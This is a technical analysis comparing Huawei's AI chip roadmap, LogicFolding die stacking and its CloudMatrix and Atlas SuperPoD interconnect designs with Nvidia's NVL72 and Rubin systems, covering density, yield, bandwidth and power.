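Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. Foreign companies have outsourced packaging for decades to three large Chinese firms, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. According to The Straits Times, Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan wrote that the "effective gap is narrowing", partly because of multi-die design and advanced packaging.

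Nvidia is also using these methods, and it starts with denser dies. The largest package TSMC offers in 2026 has room for 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC plans to raise that to 9.5 times in 2027 and to 14 times, or nearly 12,000 square millimetres for logic and memory together, in 2028. Nvidia's Rubin also moves input and output circuits to separate dies, which leaves more of the main dies for arithmetic. Packaging can help Huawei keep up with its own roadmap, but it is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia.

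### Other Chinese designers

Huawei's domestic rivals publish fewer specifications, and many of the figures they have released are a year or more old.

Moore Threads, which also makes graphics cards, lists its S5000 at up to 1 petaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, with 80 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Those figures match the 950PR's 8-bit speed and bandwidth, but the S5000 has less memory. T-Head's PPU accelerator, which Chinese state television showed in September 2025, has 96 gigabytes of HBM2E.

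In 2022 Biren announced the BR100, which it said would reach about 1 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, more than the 910C. But Biren had designed the chip for TSMC's factories and soon lost access to them. Baidu said in late 2025 that it would release the M100, a chip for running models, in 2026 and the M300, which can also train them, in 2027. Hygon builds accelerators alongside server processors that it first developed under a licence from the American company AMD. Cambricon sells more AI chips than most of these companies but has disclosed little about its main product, the Siyuan 590.

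On paper, the best of these chips are comparable to Huawei's current ones, but none of the published figures comes close to the B300.

### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

Huawei presented its longer-term plan in a keynote at ISCAS 2026, a conference on circuit design. The general idea, which Huawei calls Tau Scaling, is to reduce tau, the time a system spends computing and moving data, at every level from the wires inside a chip to the network between racks. Huawei offers this as an alternative to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But Tau Scaling is closer to a design philosophy than to a testable prediction like Moore's law, and Epoch AI points out that every major chip designer is trying to optimize the whole system.

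LogicFolding is the most concrete part of the plan. Designers split a block of logic into two parts and place one on top of the other:

1. They divide the circuit so that parts that exchange a lot of data lie directly above each other.
2. The foundry makes the two layers separately, on its existing process.
3. Other machines polish both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat.
4. A hybrid bonder joins the copper pads on the two layers. This allows far more connections in the same area than the solder bumps in an HBM stack.

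The transistors do not get any smaller, but twice as many can fit in the same footprint. The wires also get shorter, which matters because of the way a wire delays a signal. Its delay is roughly

**τ = R × C**

where R is the wire's resistance and C its capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change its voltage. Both increase with length, so a wire that is twice as long is about four times as slow. Take a square block of logic with sides of 2 millimetres. Wires run along a grid, so the longest direct route, from corner to corner, is 4 millimetres. If the designers fold the block into two layers, each side shrinks to 1.41 millimetres and the longest route to 2.83. The hop between the layers adds almost nothing. The route is 29 percent shorter, and its delay falls by half.

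Designers break up long wires with buffers, small amplifiers that limit the delay but use area and power. Folded circuits need fewer buffers, so they save some of both. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, so shortening that path can raise the chip's speed.

Huawei also wants to put memory on top of logic. In today's AI chips, data enters and leaves through the edges of the logic die. Doubling a die's length and width gives it four times the area for calculation but only twice the edge, so each arithmetic unit gets half as much data. Stacking logic on logic makes the problem worse because it adds calculation without adding edge. Memory bonded to the face of the die could send data through the die's whole area.

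### What the folded phone chip achieved

Huawei is trying LogicFolding first in its 2026 Kirin phone processor. By its own figures, Huawei gets 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power use and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. The chip may not achieve the full power saving and the higher speed at once, since designers usually trade one for the other.

Huawei's density figure counts the transistors in both layers but only one layer's footprint. Folding a whole chip would double its density on that basis, so a gain of 54 percent suggests that Huawei folded about half of it. The foundry still has to process the silicon in both layers, so folding doesn't produce more transistors per wafer.

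Huawei's transistor density for 2025 is also higher than outsiders have measured. Huawei gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for 2025 and 238 million for the folded chip, a gain of 54 percent. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million in the 2025 Kirin. If the same gain applies to their figure, the folded chip would have about 175 million, more than TSMC's 5 nm process but well below the 224 million of the process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

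Huawei expects the Kirin's density to grow by only about 5 percent a year after 2026, to 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, and then to jump to 400 million in 2031. By Huawei's way of counting, two full layers could hold at most 310 million, so Epoch AI thinks the company will spend the years to 2030 folding more of the chip into two layers. Reaching 400 million would need a third layer, denser circuits or both. Huawei describes the result as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, but Epoch AI expects it to have worse power efficiency, yield and cost than a real 1.4 nm process.

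A third layer would make Huawei more dependent on restricted tools. Two layers can face each other with their pads touching, but signals to a third layer have to pass through the silicon of the middle one. This requires many more through-silicon vias, and US export controls cover the machines that fill the vias with metal.

### Why a large AI chip is harder to fold

Yield is the first obstacle. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-die stacks made from phone dies would have two good dies. With dies of 800 square millimetres, 12 percent of the dies would be good, so about 1 percent of the stacks would work even if the bonding never failed.

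This comparison makes folding look somewhat worse than it is. If Huawei folded the existing 400-square-millimetre die into two layers of 200 square millimetres each, the total area would stay the same, so random defects would ruin the same share of chips, about 65 percent. Stacking causes extra losses when Huawei uses it to add silicon. Two wafers of 400-square-millimetre dies provide about 98 good dies, enough for 49 packages with two dies side by side. If Huawei bonded the two wafers together before cutting them, it would get 140 stacks, of which only 17 would have two good dies.

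Testing the dies before bonding them would avoid most of that loss, and some machines can bond single dies. But half of a folded logic block is difficult to test alone because it doesn't work without the other half. Epoch AI also thinks that LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers. SMIC would have to cut its defects to about a tenth of the level in this example before 90 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies worked, and even then one stack in five would have a bad layer. Switching off faulty cores would make some of these stacks usable.

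Heat is another problem with stacking AI chips. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, or 0.07 watts per square millimetre for a die the size of the Kirin 9020. An AI chip that drew 500 watts over 800 square millimetres would produce nearly nine times as much heat per unit of area. Stacking two such layers would double that, and the heat from one would have to pass through the other to reach the cooler. Electricity has to travel through the stack in the opposite direction.

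Shorter wires would help limit the heat. If Huawei folded an AI chip into half its footprint and cut its power use by 41 percent, as it reports for the Kirin, heat per unit of area would rise by only 18 percent. An AI chip may save less, because much of its power goes to arithmetic and to moving data to and from memory outside the die.

### 2028 for Nvidia, 2030 for Huawei

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in three more generations of phone chips before using it in an Ascend AI chip. It sells tens of millions of phones, so its engineers will have many chips to learn from, and phone dies are small, so each defect wastes less silicon. The Ascend 960, 970 and 980 will all have unstacked logic. The first Ascend to use LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030.

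Nvidia's Feynman generation is expected in 2028 and will reportedly stack dies too, on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class A16 process. Epoch AI estimates that two layers of A16 logic would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with about 137 million for an unstacked Ascend on N+4. Nvidia's density advantage would grow from about two times to nearly four. The estimate assumes that both layers use A16 and contain logic. If Nvidia fills one of them mostly with memory or connections, its advantage in calculating speed will be smaller.

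Nvidia's Feynman could be delayed, as Rubin Ultra was. But even if it were a year late, Nvidia would have a stacked AI chip on the market before Huawei's first one is due.

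## CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72: two ways to connect chips

Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025 as a rival to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each of its Ascend 910C chips calculates less than a third as fast as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The system is still faster overall because it has more than five times as many chips, but it needs a much bigger network and almost four times as much electricity.

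Huawei also sells the system as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Huawei (2025) said in September that it had shipped more than 300 systems in 2025, to over 20 customers. Those systems contain about 115,000 chips, less than a fifth of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei shipped in 2025. The other 910Cs either shipped later in the year or went into smaller systems.

### One rack of copper

An NVL72 is a single liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell chips and 36 server processors. Nine switch trays sit in the middle, with ten compute trays above them and eight below, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*. The switch trays contain 18 switch chips. Every Blackwell chip has one link to each switch chip, according to FiberMall, which sells networking parts. Each link carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a Blackwell chip can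 send 900 gigabytes a second over its 18 links.

A switch chip has room for 72 links, which is why the domain has 72 chips. No ports remain for a second rack.

The links run through more than 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack, about two miles of wire in total, according to Nvidia. Copper is cheap and reliable and needs no lasers. But at these speeds an electrical signal fades within a couple of metres, so Nvidia has to pack all the chips close together. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, far too much for ordinary air cooling.

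### Sixteen racks joined by fibre

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written by Huawei's own engineers and the cloud company SiliconFlow, gives the fullest description of Huawei's system. Twelve compute racks hold four servers each. Each server has eight Ascend 910Cs, four of Huawei's Kunpeng server processors and seven switch chips. Four communication racks hold another 112 switch chips, in seven groups of 16. Each of a server's seven switch chips connects to all 16 chips in one of the groups.

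The size of this domain also depends on the number of switch ports. Each switch chip in the communication racks has 48 ports, one for each server, and each server has eight AI chips, for a total of 384 AI chips.

The network is non-blocking, so all the AI chips can send at full speed at once. According to BestHub's *Inside Huawei's CloudMatrix384*, each Ascend can send 392 gigabytes a second, or 3,136 for the eight in a server. The server's seven switch chips can each pass 448 gigabytes a second to the communication racks, which also totals 3,136. The server processors use the same network, so heavy traffic from them could still slow the Ascends down.

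In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, which would have joined 256 H100s with optical links and two levels of switches. It never put the system into production because the design was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Huawei accepted those drawbacks because its chips are weaker. Its system has 448 switch chips for 384 AI chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 18 for 72, so Huawei uses almost five times as many switch chips per AI chip.

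Huawei's system also contains 6,912 optical modules, including those for the scale-out network. If 1% of them failed each year, a single CloudMatrix would have 69 failures a year, more than one a week. Software therefore has to keep the system running when parts fail. Huawei's xDeepServe team, which runs Huawei Cloud's model-serving software, describes its approach in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). The team used to restart the whole cluster after a failure. Its software now probes the links for faults and can recover individual components.

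### Copper or optical inside the rack?

Sources disagree about whether the links within Huawei's racks are optical or copper. Patel, Nishball and Xie describe the system as "100% Optics, 0% Copper", and *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, also says the links within racks are optical. Epoch AI says Huawei uses copper within a rack and optics between racks.

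An Ascend probably connects to the switch chips in its own server through copper on the circuit board, because the other links seem to use all the optical modules. BestHub's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme* counts 2,688 optical links between the compute racks and the communication racks. With a module at each end, they need 5,376 modules. Patel and colleagues count 14 modules per chip, which gives the same number for 384 chips. The remaining 1,536 modules would serve the scale-out network.

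The system uses copper inside each server, but two servers in the same rack apparently have no direct connection. A message between them travels by fibre to a communication rack and back.

### One message in each system

Suppose a chip in the top tray of an NVL72 has to send a block of results to a chip in the bottom tray.

1. The sending chip splits the data among its 18 links.
2. Each of the 18 switch chips forwards its part to the receiving chip.
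3. The receiving chip stores the parts in its memory.

In Nvidia's NVL72, data travels electrically between any two chips in the rack through one level of switches, so every route is equally short.

In the CloudMatrix 384, a message between chips in different servers takes a longer route.

1. The sending chip passes the data to the switch chips in its own server.
2. Optical modules turn the signals into light and send them to the communication racks.
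3. Switch chips there forward the data over fibre to the receiving server.
4. That server's switch chips deliver it to the receiving chip's memory.

The data passes through three levels of switches, and optical modules convert it between electricity and light four times. Zuo and colleagues report that this adds less than a microsecond to the time a message takes inside one server, and reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent. The fibre itself adds very little delay. According to China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*, each server is within 10 metres of the switches in the communication racks, a distance that light in a fibre covers in about 0.05 microseconds.

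Software adds more delay than the extra switches. In xDeepServe, a program on the sending chip copies the data into a small buffer, writes it into the other chip's memory and updates a counter there. A program on the receiving chip checks the counter repeatedly and, when it changes, copies the data to its final place and sends back a confirmation. For messages smaller than a megabyte, the exchange takes less than 20 microseconds. One die can send 196 gigabytes a second, so moving a megabyte would take about 5 microseconds at full speed. Copying and confirming take up much of the rest, and xDeepServe has a version that avoids the extra copies.

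### What Huawei gains from numbers alone

The table compares the two systems, using figures from SemiAnalysis that Tom's Hardware reproduced. BF16 is a 16-bit number format. The last two columns show the ratio of Huawei's figure to Nvidia's, for the whole system and for each chip.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio, whole system | Ratio, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 | – |
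| BF16 speed (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| HBM (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 | 0.72 |

Nvidia's chip outperforms Huawei's on every measure. Huawei's system has higher totals only because it uses 5.3 times as many chips. A system of 384 Blackwells would reach 960 petaFLOP/s, more than three times the CloudMatrix's speed.

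The choice of number format also favours Huawei. The efficiency figures in Zuo and colleagues' paper imply that a 910C can do about 1.5 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, or about 580 quadrillion for the whole system. The NVL72 does 360 quadrillion at 8 bits, so Huawei's lead is similar. But the 910C has no hardware for 4-bit numbers, and the NVL72 reaches 720 quadrillion with them. For a model that works well in 4 bits, Nvidia's system is therefore about 25 percent faster than Huawei's running at 8 bits. The figure of 1,440 quadrillion in heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* applies only when the chip can skip numbers that are zero.

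Good system design lets Huawei build a fast machine from weak chips, but each machine needs more of the scarce parts that China finds hardest to make. One CloudMatrix contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 HBM stacks, while an NVL72 contains 144 dies and 576 stacks. At the yield estimated earlier for SMIC, the 768 dies would take about 55 wafers, before packaging losses.

The network gives Huawei one advantage. Relative to its computing speed, a 910C can send about 1.25 times as much data to other chips as a Blackwell can, so its arithmetic units should spend less time waiting for the network if the software uses the links well.

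### Why Huawei built such a large domain

Zuo and colleagues explain the design with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, most of which belong to small sub-networks called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to eight of its 256 experts, along with one more that every token uses. A system can therefore put different experts on different chips, but the chips must exchange data at every layer.

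This traffic runs over a network called the **Unified Bus**, which connects all the Ascends and server processors and lets any chip read or write another chip's memory directly. CloudMatrix also has a slower scale-out network between supernodes and an ordinary data-centre network for storage and management.

For decode, Huawei typically uses a group of 160 chips, or 320 dies, with one expert on each die. The dies hold the 256 different experts, 32 copies of the expert that every token uses, and 32 spare copies that spread the load. Each token takes less time because no die has to run several experts in turn.

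A group of 160 chips is too large for an NVL72, but 160 Ascend 910Cs have only about as much BF16 speed as 50 Blackwells, which would fit in one. Huawei needs a large domain partly because it takes more of its chips to match the speed of one Nvidia rack.

The Unified Bus compares well with the older Nvidia systems that many Chinese companies own. DeepSeek served R1 on H800s, spreading decode over 144 chips in 18 servers connected by a slower network. Zuo and colleagues measured communication times with 256 processors. Sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on H800s. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s.

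But the CloudMatrix test used only part of the network's speed. Each die sent 54 gigabytes a second in the first step and 103 in the second, out of a possible 196. Zuo and colleagues say their software for the first step slows down as the group grows, and leave this for later work. They did not run the same test on an NVL72, whose links are much faster than those between H800 servers.

A **prefill** group needs only 16 chips. Two decode groups and four prefill groups would fill a CloudMatrix exactly, and an operator can change the mix as demand changes. When prefill ends, the system sends the KV cache to the decode group over the scale-out network. Each request needs only one such transfer, and using a separate network keeps the transfer from slowing decode. xDeepServe also runs prefill on older Ascend 910Bs outside the supernode, which suggests that prefill gains less than decode from the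 supernode's expensive network.

The Unified Bus also allows **pooled memory**. Every Ascend can read all the ordinary DRAM attached to the server processors, including the DRAM in other servers. When a user returns to a long conversation, the system can reuse the stored KV cache instead of processing the old text again. In a conventional cluster, a chip might read the cache at about 256 gigabytes a second from its own server but only 25 from another, so the software tries to send the user back to the server that holds it, even if that server is busy. With a shared pool, any free chip can continue the conversation.

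Zuo and colleagues tested the pool with both the Unified Bus and the ordinary data-centre network. The Unified Bus made prefill up to 1.52 times as fast. An operator's gain depends on how often users send text that the system has already processed.

Huawei designed the system before mixture-of-experts models became widespread, so it suits them partly by luck. According to Zuo and colleagues, Huawei originally aimed to speed up communication in large training and serving jobs generally.

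### How much more electricity it needs

CloudMatrix draws 3.9 times as much power as an NVL72 and calculates 1.7 times as fast, so it does 2.3 times less work per watt:

**559 kW / 300 petaFLOP/s = 1.86 watts per teraFLOP/s**

**145 kW / 180 petaFLOP/s = 0.81 watts per teraFLOP/s**

A teraFLOP/s is a thousandth of a petaFLOP/s. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more in decode, CloudMatrix needs 1.8 times as much power.

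These are estimates, and others differ. Patel and colleagues' SemiAnalysis article now puts CloudMatrix's power use at 4.1 times that of an NVL72, or 2.5 times as much per unit of speed. China Research Collective estimates that CloudMatrix uses 350 to 500 kilowatts. At the low end of that range, it would need only 1.4 times as much power per unit of speed as Nvidia's system. But the collective doesn't show how it got its estimate, so the SemiAnalysis figures are a better guide.

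The next table shows what a 100-megawatt site could hold if all its power went to the computing systems and none to cooling.

| | Systems | AI chips | BF16 speed (exaFLOP/s) | HBM (petabytes) | HBM bandwidth (petabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 178 | 68,000 | 53 | 8.8 | 219 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 689 | 50,000 | 124 | 9.5 | 397 |

Huawei's lead in total memory disappears when both sites have the same power supply. To match the Nvidia site's computing speed, a Chinese developer would need 231 megawatts and about 159,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than a third of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

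### Does this matter in China?

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon, not power. They point out that China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid since 2011. Tom's Hardware reported that electricity in mainland China cost an average of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022, and $56 in some regions in 2025. The 2025 price is not a national average, so comparing the two may overstate the drop.

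At $56 per megawatt-hour, a CloudMatrix running at full power all year uses about $274,000 worth of electricity, excluding cooling. NVL72s with the same total speed would use about $119,000 worth, or $155,000 less. The 384 Ascends cost about $6.3 million at the September 2026 price of 110,000 yuan each, so the extra electricity each year costs about 2.5 percent of the price of the chips. Even if power cost twice as much, the chips would be by far the larger expense.

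In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for some large data centres that used domestic chips. Tech companies had complained that Chinese chips raised their electricity costs. So local governments could afford to offset the chips' inefficiency.

China also has enough electricity for the chips it can make. If the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 each used as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, they would draw about 2.2 gigawatts. Over a year, that is about 0.2 percent of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours that China consumes. Matching Nvidia's entire 2026 output with CloudMatrix systems would take about 42 gigawatts, or nearly 4 percent of China's consumption. It would also take 29 million Ascend 910Cs, almost 70 times as many as Huawei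 is likely to make, so chip supply is a much tighter limit than electricity.

Even with a national power surplus, a data centre can run short if its local grid connection is too small, and the cheapest power is often far from the big coastal cities. A less efficient cluster also needs more transformers and cooling equipment, which cost money even if the electricity is cheap. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes the extra power use as viable in China but a big hurdle where energy is expensive, which makes the system harder to sell abroad.

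### Nvidia's current rack

The GB200 NVL72 was the right comparison for the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025, but Nvidia is now in full production of its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also joins 72 chips in one rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| BF16 speed (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 288 |
| HBM (TB) | 49.2 | 20.7 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 1,400 |
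| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | 134 | 108 |

One Rubin rack has almost the same BF16 speed as Huawei's 16 racks, and more memory bandwidth. It is about 2.2 times as fast with 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia has lowered some of Vera Rubin's specifications since the launch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* listed the rack's memory bandwidth as 1,600 terabytes a second, or about 22 per chip. Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 per chip, which is twice the bandwidth of the planned Ascend 960DT, down from 2.3 times. The page also lists a link speed of 1.5 terabytes a second each way, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.8. At the lower speed, Rubin's links are 1.4 times as fast as the 960DT's, down from 1.6 times.

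The difference in efficiency has grown. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips with a total BF16 speed of 160 exaFLOP/s. That is three times what CloudMatrix systems would provide with the same power. Nvidia's figure seems to cover the whole site, including cooling. If a fifth of the CloudMatrix site's power also went to cooling and other overheads, the Nvidia site would be about 3.7 times as fast.

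Huawei's newer systems, which join thousands of Ascend 950 chips, are closer in date to Rubin. The CloudMatrix 384 still has more than twice the memory of a Rubin rack, but that memory comes largely from China's shrinking stockpile of foreign HBM.

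## From hundreds of chips to thousands: the Atlas SuperPoDs

Huawei designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the successor to the CloudMatrix 384, to join up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in one scale-up domain. Announcing it in September 2025, Xu said the full-size system fills 160 cabinets, 128 with chips and 32 with switches. Xu also announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips for late 2027. A year after these announcements, Huawei presented a smaller 960 system, the Atlas 960E, with 4,096 chips.

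| | Chips | Cabinets | FP8 speed (petaFLOP/s) | HBM (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 160 | 8,000 | 1,152 |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 220 | 30,000 | 4,460 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | – | 8,000 | about 1,000 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1 | 1,260 | 20.7 |

Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's Rubin rack. He counted each of the two dies in a Rubin chip as a processor but counted a two-die Ascend as one. The Atlas 950 would have 114 times as many packaged chips. Even so, six or seven Rubin racks match the computing speed of its 160 cabinets. Matching their memory bandwidth takes 21 racks at the 22 terabytes a second per chip that Nvidia first gave for Rubin, or 23 at its lowered figure. Matching their memory capacity takes 56, so the Atlas 950's advantage over a Rubin rack is much larger in memory capacity than in computing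 speed.

### Why the network can't stay non-blocking

In the CloudMatrix 384, each central switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server. At eight AI chips per server, a system with 8,192 AI chips would have 1,024 servers. To connect them all, Huawei would need either switch chips with 1,024 ports or another layer of switches and another set of optical links.

The number of optical modules alone would be a problem. The fastest modules in common use carry 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, so a chip that sends 1 terabyte a second needs ten links, with a module at each end. One layer of links for 8,192 chips would therefore take about 164,000 modules, compared with 5,376 in the CloudMatrix's scale-up network. A second layer would double the number.

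Huawei's alternative is to give chips fast connections to their neighbours and slower ones to distant chips. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, describe the design, which has four levels:

1. Eight chips sit on a board, and each has a direct link to the other seven.
2. Eight boards form a rack of 64 chips. Each chip also has a direct link to one chip on each of the other seven boards.
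3. Sixteen racks, in a grid of four by four, form a pod of 1,024 chips. Each rack has cables to the three others in its row and the three others in its column.
4. Large switches join up to eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips.

Liao and colleagues estimate that 87 percent of the cables are plain copper and about a metre long, and that only 6 percent are optical.

This works if most data travels only a short distance. In a model with 2 trillion weights that Huawei analysed, 97 percent of training traffic came from tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations among several chips, and sequence parallelism, which splits a long text. Tensor parallelism usually involves 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, so its traffic can stay in one rack. Combining the results of separate copies of the model requires long-distance links but accounted for just over 1 percent of the traffic.

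### What 1 terabyte a second means

The Ascend 950 can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but Epoch AI stresses that this rate is not guaranteed between any given pair of chips. Liao and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how much lower the rate between two chips could be.

Each chip in UB-Mesh has 72 lanes, the basic connections that make up a link. At 112 gigabits a second per lane, a common speed, they carry about 1 terabyte a second in total. This matches the 950's figure, so the chip in the paper probably has the same connections.

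By default, 16 of each chip's 72 lanes lead out of the rack. If the other 56 are split evenly among the chip's 14 direct neighbours, each neighbour gets four. A rack of 64 chips so has 1,024 outgoing lanes. Its six cables to other racks have 128 lanes each, which leaves 256 lanes to the switches between pods, or four per chip. The table shows how much each chip can send when all chips send at once.

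| Route | Lanes per chip | Gigabytes a second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| All links together | 72 | 1,000 |
| To one direct neighbour | 4 | 56 |
| Out of the rack, to all destinations | 16 | 224 |
| To one other rack, by the direct cable | 2 | 28 |
| To other pods | 4 | 56 |

When all 64 chips in one rack send data to the rack beside it, the direct cable gives each chip only 28 gigabytes a second. Huawei's All-Path Routing also sends data on detours through other racks and the large switches. The sending chip writes the route into a short header, and chips along the way forward the data. Detours could raise the rate to 224 gigabytes a second per chip, but only if other racks aren't using those links. A Blackwell chip in an NVL72 keeps its full 900 gigabytes a second even when all 72 chips are sending.

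The usual measure of a network's long-distance capacity is its **bisection bandwidth**, the data rate between two halves of the system when each sends as much as it can to the other. In this example, the halves are four pods each:

**4,096 chips × 56 gigabytes a second = 229 terabytes a second**

A non-blocking network would carry about 4,100 terabytes a second, or 18 times as much. Huawei advertises an "interconnect bandwidth" of 16 petabytes (16,000 terabytes) a second. That figure is 8,192 chips times 2 terabytes a second each, with sending and receiving added together, and it includes all the traffic that never leaves a rack.

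The real Atlas 950 probably exceeds 229 terabytes a second. The paper's design needs only about 64 large switches to join eight pods, and they would not fill 32 cabinets. Xu also said that optical links connect all the cabinets, while the paper's design uses copper between the racks of a pod. But Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth or the bandwidth between a given pair of distant chips, so outsiders can't tell how close the 8,192 chips come to working as one machine.

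Huawei's Atlas 960E uses near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip (董 and 白, 2026, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*). The system has 5,500 of Huawei's Hi-ONE optical units, each carrying 7.2 terabits a second. If every optical link has a unit at both ends, each chip can send about 600 gigabytes a second out of its cabinet. That is more than half of its total link speed, compared with 22 percent in UB-Mesh. Huawei may have made the network much less uneven by halving the number of chips.

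### Simulated cost and performance

Liao and colleagues compared UB-Mesh with a non-blocking network in a simulator they had checked against prototype hardware. With direct links inside the racks, a system of 8,192 chips trained models at 93 to 96 percent of the non-blocking system's speed. Using direct links between racks as well slowed training by less than a further 1 percent.

The savings were much larger. UB-Mesh needed 98 percent fewer large switches and 93 percent fewer optical modules, and the network's share of the system's cost fell from 67 to 20 percent. If the rest of the system cost the same, the network became about 88 percent cheaper. Using Huawei's internal prices, Liao and colleagues calculated that UB-Mesh delivered 2.04 times as much performance for the money.

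For Huawei, though, chip supply is a tighter constraint than money. An American company could spend the savings on more chips, but a Chinese company may find none to buy. Losing 5 percent of training speed on 8,192 chips is like losing about 410 chips. That is an acceptable loss for a network that Huawei can build, but it adds to the demand for scarce silicon. The design also uses many small switches, 72 for each rack of 64 chips.

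Huawei makes a bolder claim for the Atlas 960E. According to 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, utilization in a Huawei simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster was 2.75 times as high with supernodes of about 4,000 chips as with ordinary eight-chip servers. Huawei also said that communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in the ordinary cluster. If communication took 40 percent, eliminating it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. Eliminating it could produce a 2.75-fold gain only if it took at least 64 percent of the time. Eight-chip servers are also a weak baseline, because both Nvidia and Huawei have sold much larger domains since 2025.

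Xu's own forecasts for the Atlas 950 are more modest. He expected it to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, using 21 times as many chips. Each 950DT would therefore do about 80 percent as much training work as a 910C. The 950DT's smaller dies and the uneven network may each explain part of the difference.

### Bigger domains at Google and Nvidia

A pod of Google's Ironwood, the seventh generation of its TPU accelerator, already connects 9,216 chips, more than the Atlas 950 does. The pod's network is a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects to six neighbours and opposite faces connect to each other. Google builds the pod from cubes of 64 chips and joins the cubes with optical circuit switches, which redirect light without converting it to electricity.

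A torus has little long-distance capacity for its size. If Google arranges the 144 cubes four by six by six, a cut through the middle crosses 768 links, less than 3 percent of the links on the chips in one half. The share in the UB-Mesh example is nearly 6 percent. A message may need up to 32 hops to reach a distant chip. Yet Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so low bisection bandwidth does not rule out good results. Software does have to place the work carefully, which Google has practiced for years.

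Nvidia has kept its domains small because its chips are powerful enough to do much of the communication-heavy work within one rack. It plans to join 576 Rubin Ultra chips, using copper inside each rack and optics between racks. That system has reportedly been delayed to 2028. The generation after that could join 1,152 chips in eight racks.

Xu predicted that the Atlas 950 would stay ahead of Nvidia's NVL576 "on all fronts". At the time, NVL576 meant 576 dies in 144 packages. Epoch AI estimates Rubin Ultra at 38 petaFLOP/s at FP4, so 576 packaged chips would reach about 22,000 petaFLOP/s. The Atlas 950's 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, about 14 times as many chips, would reach 16,000.

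### Which workloads gain

Mixture-of-experts models have the most to gain from a large domain, because an operator can spread their experts over more of Huawei's weak chips.

Individual messages in this work are small. Epoch AI cites a Huawei claim that 96 percent are two bytes long, but that figure is very unlikely to describe the tokens themselves, since one token's data in DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 7 kilobytes at one byte per number. For a single token, network delay matters more than bandwidth, because sending the data takes 0.13 microseconds even at 56 gigabytes a second, while Xu put the network's delay at 2.1 microseconds.

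But chips send many tokens at once. Suppose a chip is serving 96 users and sends each user's token to eight experts on other chips, for a total of 5.5 megabytes per layer. Sending the data for all 58 of R1's layers with experts takes 0.3 milliseconds at 1 terabyte a second, 1.4 milliseconds at 224 gigabytes a second and 5.7 milliseconds at 56 gigabytes a second. Collecting the results takes at least as long. A 950DT with full memory needs up to 36 milliseconds to read all of that memory for each new token, so traffic between racks adds little, while traffic between pods would slow the system noticeably.

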